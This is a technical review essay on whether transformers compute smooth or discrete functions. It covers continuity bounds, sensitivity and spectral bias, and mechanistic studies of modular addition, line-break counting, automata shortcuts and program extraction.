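The experiments agree with the theorems, but they also fit other explanations. Most models, given ten repetitions of a pattern such as 0001, could continue it only up to some critical period, though two Gemma models showed no such limit in the range tested. In Llama 2, the critical period rose with the number of repetitions shown. Continuing these patterns requires counting zeros, which models may do badly for reasons unrelated to continuity.

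In another test, models had to say whether a Python function contained a syntax error. The correct and faulty versions differed in one token. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave different answers to the two versions in 21 per cent of the pairs, and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, in none. Larger Gemma 3 models gave different answers more often than smaller ones, which suggests that model ability matters as well as input length. A better test would keep the function fixed and add irrelevant text before it, so that only the fraction of changed tokens varied.

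Continuity may be almost the only restriction that the transformer architecture places on how outputs vary between inputs. In *Transformers through the lens of support-preserving maps between measures*, Furuya, de Hoop and Lassas (2025) describe a prompt as a distribution of tokens and show that transformers can approximate any map in which each token's output depends continuously on that token and the distribution.

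### How many outputs are possible

If nearby prompts give nearby outputs and the computer stores numbers with limited precision, the model can tell only a limited number of prompts apart. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turn this into a bound. A prompt of m vectors with d entries each, inside a ball of radius r and with precision ε, can produce at most

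(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different texts when the model always picks the likeliest token. There are |V|ⁿ texts of n tokens from a vocabulary V. Once n exceeds m · d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|, some texts are therefore out of reach, and beyond that the reachable share shrinks exponentially.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze several language models and optimised one to five prompt vectors to make each model reproduce a target text. This worked up to a certain text length, then failed abruptly. That length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. The simple bound was 8 to 20 times too high. Accounting for the uneven shape of the space the vectors occupy, and for some tokens being easier to reach than others, reduced this to 5 to 11 times.

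These prompts are free vectors, which can hold far more information than words. Ordinary prompts have a lower limit. A fixed procedure turns each prompt into one text, so prompts of m tokens can produce at most |V|ᵐ texts.

Meyer and colleagues also bound the number of outputs for prompts of any length, by assuming that the model can't distinguish prompts whose token distributions are close enough. With 1,536 dimensions and r = 1,000ε, this limit matters only for texts of more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ tokens, so it can't explain why, in their last experiment, models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed suddenly on somewhat longer ones. Those models more likely learned a copying method that doesn't work on longer strings.

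### When a probability becomes a word

Always picking the most likely token adds a jump that the network itself doesn't contain. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a flat slice through the space of last-layer vectors in Qwen2, coloured by the most likely next token. The slice divides into patches with sharp borders. Any network, however smooth, would produce such a picture, because each border is the set of points where two tokens have equal scores.

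Suppose the only plausible answers are "yes" and "no", and the score of "yes" minus that of "no" rises from −0.02 to 0.02. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.495 to 0.505. If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The model's next input is then the embedding of "yes", the same as if the probability had been 0.99. The text doesn't record how close the decision was, so that information can affect later tokens only through attention to the internal vectors at the earlier position.

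When a model always picks the most likely token, a change in the input affects the text only if it changes which token ranks first at some step. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a change can reverse their order and alter everything that follows. With sampling, the probability of a whole text varies continuously with the input embeddings because it is the product of its tokens' probabilities, even though each sampled text is discrete.

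In step-by-step reasoning, a model writes intermediate results before its answer. Choosing a token at each step removes small errors before they accumulate, like the rounding in a chain of relays. It can also get around the continuity theorem. For example, changing any digit in a binary string changes whether the string contains an odd number of ones, so a model that answers at once with a fixed margin must fail on long enough strings. If the model instead writes "odd" or "even" after each digit it reads, each new result depends on only two tokens, the previous result and the next digit. If the previous result is the last token, the theorem doesn't restrict that token's effect.

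Pasten and colleagues note that their theorem still applies if the number of such steps is fixed, because extra layers could do the same computation. It doesn't apply if the number of steps grows with the input. Even with these steps, the model has to find the next digit among all the others, which requires sharp attention, and rounding can't repair a wrong choice. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is free of errors only 37 per cent of the time, unless the model detects and corrects its mistakes. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, from 2025, did much better than ordinary models on the Python test but still had error rates of at least 20 per cent.

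A model can also postpone the choice of a word. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) keeps upcoming tokens as adjustable vectors for a number of steps before turning them into words. In a sample of 15 tokens from GPT-2 Medium, with 16 steps for each, the leading candidate changed about eight times and settled after about 14 steps. The final choice had an average probability of only 0.21, so the delay did not shrink the jump from a graded state to a single word.

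## The case that training prefers smooth functions

The steep stretches between two prompts show that a trained network can change its output abruptly, but not which function training produces when a gradual one and an abrupt one fit the data equally well. There is good evidence that training tends to produce the gradual one, but applying that claim to text and other discrete inputs first requires a measure of how gradual a function is.

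### Sensitivity

A Boolean function takes a string of zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1. Its sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses average sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness.

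Parity is whether the number of ones is even or odd. With three bits, flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the sensitivity is 3 on all eight inputs. Majority returns 1 if ones outnumber zeros. No single flip changes the majority of 000 or 111, so the sensitivity there is 0. On the other six inputs, such as 110, flipping either of the two matching bits changes the majority and flipping the other bit doesn't, so the sensitivity is 2. Majority's average sensitivity is 12/8, or 1.5.

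The gap widens with length. The table uses the formulas for majority on any number of bits from *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026).

| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 101 | none |
| Majority | 8.0 | 51 | 84% |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | none |

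Average sensitivity is also a kind of average frequency. If each bit is +1 or −1, any Boolean function is a sum of products of bits, and products of more bits oscillate faster as bits flip. The majority of three bits is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

Each squared coefficient is ¼. Weighting each one by the number of bits in its product and adding the results gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, the same average as before. Parity is the product of all the bits, so it has the highest possible frequency.

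### Slow waves before fast ones

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. They then made small random changes to the trained weights, which damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fast waves depend on many weights matching precisely, so the weights that produce them fill only a small part of weight space.

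Networks also learned low frequencies before high ones in an experiment on images of handwritten digits, where a wave was added to the correct labels. A fast wave barely affected the best score on clean labels, because the network learned the digits before the wave. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that a two-layer network needs time proportional to k² to learn a wave of frequency k, so frequency 50 takes 100 times as long as frequency 5.

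### The low-sensitivity bias of transformers

These networks have no attention, so Bhattamishra and colleagues tested transformers and compared them with LSTMs. They first measured the sensitivity of models with random weights on 20-bit strings. They divided sensitivity by the string length, so parity scores 1 and a typical random function scores one half. When the weights were drawn from a wide range, most transformers scored close to zero and LSTMs scored higher. With the small starting weights that practitioners use, both scored low, transformers more so.

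They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Both fitted every label, and sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers ended up less sensitive than the LSTMs. Since random labels follow no rule, the difference must come from the networks and their training.

The two kinds of network also failed on different tasks. With 30,000 training strings of 40 bits, LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, but transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of only four bits, transformers learned it, while LSTMs memorised the training strings and stayed near chance on new ones.

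Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that the bias toward low sensitivity explains why transformers succeeded on the four-bit task, and in a related case sensitivity predicts the wrong order of difficulty. Transformers didn't generalise well on the parity of five bits among 100, although its sensitivity relative to length is 0.05, lower than the 0.1 for four bits among 40. The number of possible sets of relevant bits predicts the order better. There are 91,390 sets of four bits among 40 and about 75 million sets of five among 100. The bias also didn't appear on two datasets of film reviews, where trained transformers weren't consistently less sensitive than LSTMs.

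Later work mostly concerns robustness. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), researchers have extended the concept of sensitivity to non-Boolean functions and found that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and flatter minima. (A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.) In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Peters, Deng and colleagues credit Vasudeva and others with showing in 2025 that transformers learn functions that tolerate noisy inputs after training.

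Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on inputs with some bits flipped. When the target was the majority of five relevant bits, the median of 300 transformers did better on noisy test data than the best of 300 LSTMs. When the target was a random function of a few bits, transformers usually predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible but made errors on clean inputs.

A function that returns 1 only if five particular bits are all 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose noise flips each bit 15 per cent of the time. When all five bits are 1 in a noisy string, they were all 1 in the clean string only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). The best prediction is therefore 0 for every string, and that constant function has no sensitivity. Any learner that fits the noisy data perfectly makes this mistake, so the failure comes partly from the data. Peters and colleagues argue that the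 transformer's own bias makes the failure worse by favouring the simpler function when two fit the noisy data about equally well.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the bias by the shape of the loss in weight space. A head with bounded scores gives each of n tokens a weight of about 1/n, so flipping one bit changes the vectors at other positions by only about 1/n. Parity requires every flip to change the output by a fixed amount. Normalisation can make up the difference by dividing each vector by its standard deviation, which magnifies small changes when the standard deviation is close to zero. But a slight random change to the model's weights usually adds variation that doesn't shrink with n, so the standard deviation is no longer close to zero and the magnification is lost.

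Their theorem concerns networks that return +1 or −1. Let S be the mean squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. For long enough strings, however small the change,

S ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width

For parity, the first term is 1, the same as the error of a network that returns 0 on every string. For majority, it is about 0.8/√n, so the bound disappears as n grows. Sensitive functions therefore occupy steep, isolated points in weight space, but majority does not have to.

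Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts per length. For parity, the steepness of the loss around the solution rose steadily with length. For majority and the first-bit function, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs on 25-bit parity, the steepness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to fit the function, so these results don't measure how often training finds a solution.

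They also compared functions that fit the same data. They trained transformers on part of a random function of ten bits and let them fill in the rest. The completed function was less sensitive than the original, and new transformers trained on all of its values reached flatter minima than those trained on the original. This supports their explanation, but the theorem describes the loss around a solution and doesn't prove that gradient descent avoids steep solutions. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, which most language models don't allow.

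Kövér and colleagues study how many strings have each sensitivity, not just the average sensitivity. They prove that if normalisation uses no stabilising constant, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings, once the strings are long enough. They call a function unlearnable if fewer than N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length N have sensitivity 0, where D is the width and L the number of layers. The weights that compute such functions, which include parity, occupy zero volume in weight space.

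"Unlearnable" is a strong word for this result. With the width and depth of GPT-2 Small, the exponent is about 27, and N²⁷ exceeds the total number of N-bit strings until N is about 200. The definition also covers the function that returns the first bit of its input, yet Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers that learned functions of a single bit in strings of up to 700 bits. The proof excludes a random starting point that already computes the function at every length, and gradient descent doesn't need one. Majority falls outside the definition because most input strings have sensitivity 0, and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably.

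### Learning in steps

Parity becomes much easier if the model writes a running result after each bit, because each step then has a sensitivity of at most 2, however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, the loss around the solution stayed nearly flat even for strings of around 300 bits.

Feedback on each step can also make such functions fast to learn. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies functions that break down into a tree of two-bit functions. For the parity of eight bits, the model first writes the parities of four pairs, then combines them into two results and finally into one. If the eight bits are hidden among 100, a learner that sees only final answers has about 186 billion sets to choose from. The parity of one set is uncorrelated with the parity of any other,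 so a set with seven of the eight correct bits predicts the answers no better than a random set. With feedback on the first step, the learner has only 4,950 pairs to choose from for each result.

The kind of feedback matters more than the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct ones. Lyu and colleagues prove that one update is enough to learn the whole chain if reinforcement learning rewards each step for being correct given the model's own previous step. Supervised training on the model's own outputs needs one update for each step in the chain, because the labels for later steps help only once the earlier steps are right. Parity remains hard to learn if only the final answer is rewarded.

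The proof makes the task easier in other ways. The model has a single layer, a mask lets each step attend only to the previous one, and the feed-forward function is fixed in advance to suit the two-bit function, so training only has to learn where to attend. For parity, attention averages two bits of ±1 to get −1, 0 or 1, and the fixed function maps −1 and 1 to one answer and 0 to the other.

These results limit the claim about smoothness to what a transformer learns to compute in one pass. A chain of steps can compute parity, the most sensitive function, even though each step depends on only two of its inputs. The steps are not gradual in those two inputs either, since flipping either bit always changes their parity.

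### The interpolation view

If training prefers smooth functions, a network might answer new questions only by blending the answers to similar questions in its training data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) associates this view with François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and Mikhail Belkin's *Fit without Fear* (2021).

The view is most plausible if "similar" refers to the network's internal vectors rather than to the text, because two sentences with no words in common can have nearby vectors. A large corpus then contains close neighbours for almost any ordinary question, and a smooth function through those neighbours gives the right answer without a rule. The view can also accommodate long derivations, because each written step may resemble steps in the training data. It predicts errors where similar inputs need different answers. Yuan and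 colleagues take a similar position in their survey and cite work by Hu and others (2024), in which transformers seemed to add numbers by matching them to similar training problems and got some sums wrong even though they got neighbouring ones right.

Yuan and colleagues also cite models' low scores on very hard mathematics problems at the time of the survey. But benchmark scores don't show what one pass through the network computes, because a model can write many intermediate steps before it answers.

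### Learning XOR without direct labels

Gray tests the interpolation view on a rule that always gives the most similar inputs opposite answers. The rule is the exclusive-or (XOR) of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It sets the next state of each cell in a row of 101 from the current states of the cell and its two neighbours. Gray hides one of the eight patterns, so the network gets no feedback on a cell's next state wherever that pattern occurs. If the hidden pattern is 011, its answer is 0, but the three patterns that differ from it by one bit (111, 001 and 010) all give 1. Gray proves that several standard methods that weight examples by their similarity to the input must therefore get the hidden pattern wrong.

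The network can still learn the answer indirectly. It predicts several rows, using each prediction as the input for the next, so an error in a hidden cell causes errors in visible cells one step later. With soft unrolling, the network passes on probabilities and gradients flow back through all the steps, while with hard unrolling it passes on rounded values.

| Rule and training method | Average accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
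|---|---|---|
| Rule D, soft unrolling | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, hard unrolling | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, one step only | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| XOR, soft unrolling, 50 epochs | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, soft unrolling, 220 epochs | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |

Rule D is more complicated, covering five cells, with eight of its 32 patterns hidden. Soft unrolling clearly beats hard unrolling there, and hard unrolling is hardly better than the 62.5 per cent that Gray expects from the balance of outputs alone. The network needed graded signals to learn a discrete rule, because rounding gives gradient descent no useful slope. But the proof that interpolation fails applies to XOR, not Rule D, and results on XOR varied much more between runs.

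The results for individual patterns suggest a form of interpolation that the proof doesn't cover. In the longer XOR runs, the network got the hidden pattern right in all ten runs when that pattern was 001, 100, 011 or 110. Each of these has a visible mirror image with the same answer. The patterns 000 and 111 are their own mirror images, and the network got 000 right in only three of ten runs and 111 in only four. A network that adds the left and right neighbours can't distinguish 011 from 110, so it gets the hidden one right as soon as it learns the visible one.

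Gray's measurements of the internal vectors fit this explanation. After the first layer, a linear classifier recovered the left bit 75.4 per cent of the time and the right bit 75.3 per cent. A classifier given only the sum of two random bits would be right 75 per cent of the time, because the sum determines both bits half the time and leaves a coin toss otherwise.

This explanation doesn't account for every success. The patterns 000 and 111 succeeded in seven of 20 runs, and 010 and 101, which are also their own mirror images, succeeded in eight of 20 shorter runs. The indirect feedback probably explains those successes. Training on XOR with 011 hidden and only one step would help separate the two explanations, since a network that adds its neighbours should still succeed.

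Gray concludes more broadly that transformers can compute rules absent from their training data. However, Gray also calculates that two steps of visible cells are enough to determine every hidden value, so the data contain the missing answers through their consequences. A table of eight adjustable numbers might also learn the hidden entry if trained through the same unrolled steps. Gray also fits a polynomial to the trained networks' outputs and reports zero error as confirmation of XOR, but the polynomial has eight coefficients for eight inputs, so it would fit any function of the three bits.

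Another of Gray's experiments tested whether a transformer can combine familiar operations in a new way. The network had to identify two operations, such as AND or a shift, from a few whole numbers and write out the calculation. When Gray left one of the 49 possible pairs out of training, both of its operations still appeared in other pairs. The network was right on the omitted pair 41.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best similarity-based method.

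Gray's results count against the claim that transformers can only compare raw inputs with stored examples, but they don't rule out a smooth learned function. For example, if s is the number of ones, the smooth function (1 − cos πs)/2 agrees with XOR on all eight patterns.

### Low sensitivity with steep boundaries

Sensitivity counts how many bits of an input would change the output if flipped individually, not how abruptly each bit acts. A function that returns its first bit is a perfect switch, but its average sensitivity is 1 at any input length. A router that reads one bit to choose between two branches adds at most 1 to the average sensitivity of the branches. A bias towards low sensitivity is therefore a bias against functions in which many bits matter at once, and it still allows switches that each read a few features.

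Majority is a threshold function with low average sensitivity and a steep boundary. On 84 per cent of 101-bit strings, no single flip changes the answer. On the other 16 per cent, the number of ones is within one flip of the threshold, and flipping any one of 51 bits changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin also define sensitivity for graded outputs. By their measure, the average of the bits scores about 0.01 and majority scores 8, so the bias favours the gradual average over the threshold. But their bound on steepness in weight space depends on sensitivity divided by length, which is 0.08 for this majority function and 1 for parity.

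Spectral bias also allows a network to learn steps. A square wave jumps between two values, but its lowest-frequency sine component accounts for 81 per cent of its variance, and the next component, at three times the frequency, accounts for 9 per cent. If learning time grows with the square of frequency, a network takes nine times as long to learn the second component, which begins to steepen the wave, as it does to learn the first. A network that has learned a switch by the end of training can therefore spend much of training computing a smooth approximation of it.

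A network can also be steep in a few directions and gradual in the rest. Rahaman and colleagues show that the high-frequency content of a ReLU network falls off quickly in almost every direction of the input space, but can fall off slowly at right angles to the boundaries between linear regions. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that changes that improved image classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples. This pattern resembles the stable regions in language models.

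## Continuous and discrete algorithms found in trained transformers

A bias towards low sensitivity affects which functions a network learns, but a network can compute the same function in very different ways. For a few tasks, researchers have reverse-engineered trained transformers and described the procedure they found.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed modulus, as a clock does with hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with ReLU neurons to add modulo 113. The model trained on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers and soon fitted them all. After about 10,000 passes over these pairs, it also got nearly all the remaining pairs right.

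The network turns each number into an angle. With a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 would sit 51.4 degrees apart on a circle. Adding 5 (257.1 degrees) and 4 (205.7 degrees) gives 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. The number at that angle is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The network has only the sines and cosines of the angles, so it needs the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

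sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

In the example, the first gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

With a modulus of 113, a single circle would score the right answer only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The trained network uses five circles, on which adding 1 rotates the angle by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. Numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other number scores more than 2.6. The lead comes from adding waves that all peak together only at the right answer, which doesn't require any single unit to switch.

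The products in the identities require a nonlinear layer. A layer that can square its inputs can also multiply them, because xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, and a ReLU neuron is close to quadratic on typical inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons were close to quadratic functions of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The neurons still have thresholds, but in this network they help compute a gradual function.

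Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved the network's performance. Replacing the output scores with a weighted sum of the five waves also lowered the loss. The waves had been growing gradually before the network suddenly improved on new pairs.

Modular addition favours this trigonometric method because rotation also wraps around. The task alone doesn't explain the result, since networks trained without regularisation, such as weight decay, didn't generalise. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with one feed-forward layer and no attention use about n/2 frequencies for modulus n, that one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that different training settings produce different circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models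 on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same method in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

Modular multiplication shows how much results can depend on the analyst's method. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it used all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those studies used the wrong kind of frequency. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³ because the powers repeat every six steps, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. When frequencies are defined on the numbers ordered by exponent, the embeddings use only a few, and the neurons fall into clear groups.

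### How language models add

Language models also seem to use circles for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly, respectively. In all three, the internal vectors for numbers lay close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

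To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they gave it a sum, replaced the vector for the first number with one for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the exact vector, 7.21 with the nine-term helix fit, 6.13 with the vector's first nine principal components, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

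In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn the sum helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices. Their evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix also did worse than principal components on three of five other numerical tasks, so it doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

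The sum 36 + 59 = 95 shows why a model might need several circles. On the circle of period 100, 95 is only 3.6 degrees from 94 but 36 degrees from 85, which helps estimate the size of the answer. The circle of period 10 determines the last digit, because 94 and 95 are 36 degrees apart on it while 85 and 95 coincide.

Anthropic found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. For the same sum, one path estimated a total of about 92. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the other path as a lookup table, with a feature that activates when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

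A lookup table and a rotation can describe the same computation, although the table sounds more discrete. A sum of waves can produce a narrow peak at the pair (6, 9), and a family of such peaks can represent a rotation. Distinguishing the two would require moving an input gradually from 6 to 7 and checking whether the last digit's representation rotates steadily or jumps.

The analyst's method probably explains some of the disagreement. Nikankin and others concluded in 2024 that three models add with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the same three models. Researchers tend to find circles when they fit sine waves and rules when they check when each neuron is active.

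Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a language model that, when working out a month, also adds on circles of period 2, 5 and 10 in parallel. Goodfire changed the result by steering all the circles at once, which shows that the model can use them. But the researchers enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, so their normal effect may be much smaller.

### Counting characters on a curve

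Circles also appear in a task that ends in a yes-or-no decision. Many texts have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts them must also predict when a new line starts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the line so far has 42. Counting the space before the next word, "tin" would bring the total to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

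The model stores the character count as a position on a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance. Removing these dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the stored count with another changed whether the model broke the line.

To compare the count with the line width, certain attention heads rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset. In the simplest version, both lie on a circle. If each character turns the angle by θ, the attention score for count i and width k is proportional to

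cos(θ(k − i − ε))

which is highest when ε characters remain. This is the method of the modular adder, used for subtraction. One such head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

The model then has to check whether the next word fits. It represents the remaining space and the word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate "fits" from "doesn't fit". A boundary fitted to averaged vectors ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91 per cent of the time. The boundary shows where the decision changes, but not how steeply the probability of a line break rises there.

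Gurnee and colleagues also describe the count in terms of ten discrete features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their strengths give the position between them. If we recorded only whether each feature was on or off, ten features used this way could distinguish at most 19 positions, or blocks of about eight characters. The loss of precision might be smaller than it seems, because classifiers trained to read the count after the first layer had a typical error of 5 characters. The researchers treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. Their feature-finding method breaks a continuous quantity into pieces, so finding discrete features isn't evidence that the model counts in discrete steps.

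### Shortcuts through step-by-step machines

Other tasks are defined by discrete steps. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, reads one symbol at a time and changes its state by a rule. A transformer has far fewer layers than a long input has symbols, so it can't use one layer per step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer can still find the right state.

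Liu and colleagues' first answer is to combine instructions before applying them. For example, a machine that stores one bit might have the instructions "set to 0", "set to 1", "flip" and "keep". "Set to 1, then flip" is the same as "set to 0", and "flip, then flip" is the same as "keep". Any two instructions combine into one of the same four, so a network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 instructions, this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. They prove that this method works for every finite automaton. The construction uses nearly hard attention because each position has to retrieve particular earlier results.

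Some automata need even fewer layers. To find the parity of a string, one attention layer can average all the bits, and a feed-forward layer can then determine whether the total is odd. A large class of automata breaks down into counters that wrap around and memories that keep the latest value written. A single layer can handle either one, so the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the input. The task's structure influences the kind of attention needed, because a counter has to average over many tokens and a memory has to select one. For automata outside this class, such as one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, a fixed number of layers is enough only if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

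Shallow transformers learned many of these tasks with ordinary training. A network that succeeds with far fewer layers than steps must use a shortcut, but not necessarily the one in the proof. The learned shortcuts were also fragile and did poorly on sequence lengths not seen in training.

The parity shortcut suggests why a pattern learned at one string length doesn't fit another. Flipping one bit changes the average of n bits by 1/n, so the feed-forward layer must alternate between "odd" and "even" every 0.01 for strings of 100 bits but every 0.0067 for strings of 150. Transformers learned to work step by step instead when the training data included the intermediate states and attention favoured recent tokens.

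### Extracting programs

If a transformer has learned a discrete procedure, it should be possible to write that procedure as a short program. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. Before using it to describe trained transformers, researchers used it to compile programs into transformers with hard attention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that converting these compiled transformers into ones with more realistic weights mostly fails to preserve what the individual layers compute.

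Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite small transformers trained in the usual way as programs in a version of RASP that keeps softmax and real numbers. The rewriting is exact if each normalisation step can be replaced with a linear map. The resulting programs are huge, so the researchers remove every part that has little effect on the predictions and try to replace the rest with simple standard operations. For a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3.

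An extraction counts as successful if the program and the model make the same top prediction at every relevant position on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The models were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and compared with the programs on inputs of up to 150.

| Type of task | Model handles longer inputs | Tasks | Successful extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as copying and sorting | yes | 8 | 8 |
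| Algorithms such as copying and sorting | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

This supports the idea that networks which generalise to longer inputs have learned something like a short program. But a program can pass the test while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten. The test also compares only the top predictions, so a program can pass even if its probabilities are quite different from the model's.

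The programs mix continuous and discrete operations. The program for finding the most frequent character gives every token equal attention, which yields each character's share of the input. Its only discrete step is picking the character with the largest share. The program for nested brackets also computes shares but then applies thresholds, such as allowing another opening bracket only if fewer than four are open. Because the start symbol occurs exactly once, comparing the other shares with its share gives counts.

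In the sorting program, attention favours the smallest number larger than the current one, and a later step sharpens this into a single choice. When no larger number exists, attention spreads over many tokens, and the later step uses that spread as the signal to stop. Replacing this attention with hard attention would remove the signal.

Huang and colleagues also prove that programs in their continuous language can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a discrete language of counts and true-or-false values, if they round their intermediate results, don't use positions and take their weights from a certain set. Whether such a program counts as continuous or discrete therefore depends partly on numerical precision.

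### Choosing among four regression methods

All the procedures so far solve one fixed task. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, test whether a transformer can recognise which kind of problem it faces and choose a method to suit. Their benchmark, ROUTEBENCH, gives the model 32 examples of inputs and outputs, written out as text, and asks for the output of a new input. Each input has 24 numbers. The format never reveals which of four standard methods suits the problem:

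- Ridge regression, which keeps all coefficients small, suits problems where many inputs matter.
- Lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero, suits problems where only a few inputs matter.
- Huber regression, which limits the influence of outliers, suits very noisy data.
- Nearest neighbours, which copies from similar examples, suits rules that vary from place to place.

Zhang and Ma trained ordinary transformers with 44 to 612 million parameters on a mixture of these problems, without specifying which method to use. They labeled each model answer with the method that gives the closest answer. Route F1 measures how well these labels match the best method for each problem, and 100 is a perfect match. "Gap closed" measures how far a model's error falls from that of the best single method towards that of an ideal router, which always picks the right method.

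| Model | Error | Route F1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.239 | 48.2 | 0% |
| Fixed mixture of the four | 0.219 | 59.7 | 22.5% |
| Input-dependent soft mixture | 0.184 | 72.8 | 61.8% |
| Gumbel router | 0.176 | 77.9 | 70.8% |
| Transformer, 44 million | 0.234 | 56.4 | 5.6% |
| Transformer, 167 million | 0.182 | 77.6 | 64.0% |
| Transformer, 306 million | 0.167 | 84.1 | 80.9% |
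| Transformer, 612 million | 0.162 | 85.8 | 86.5% |
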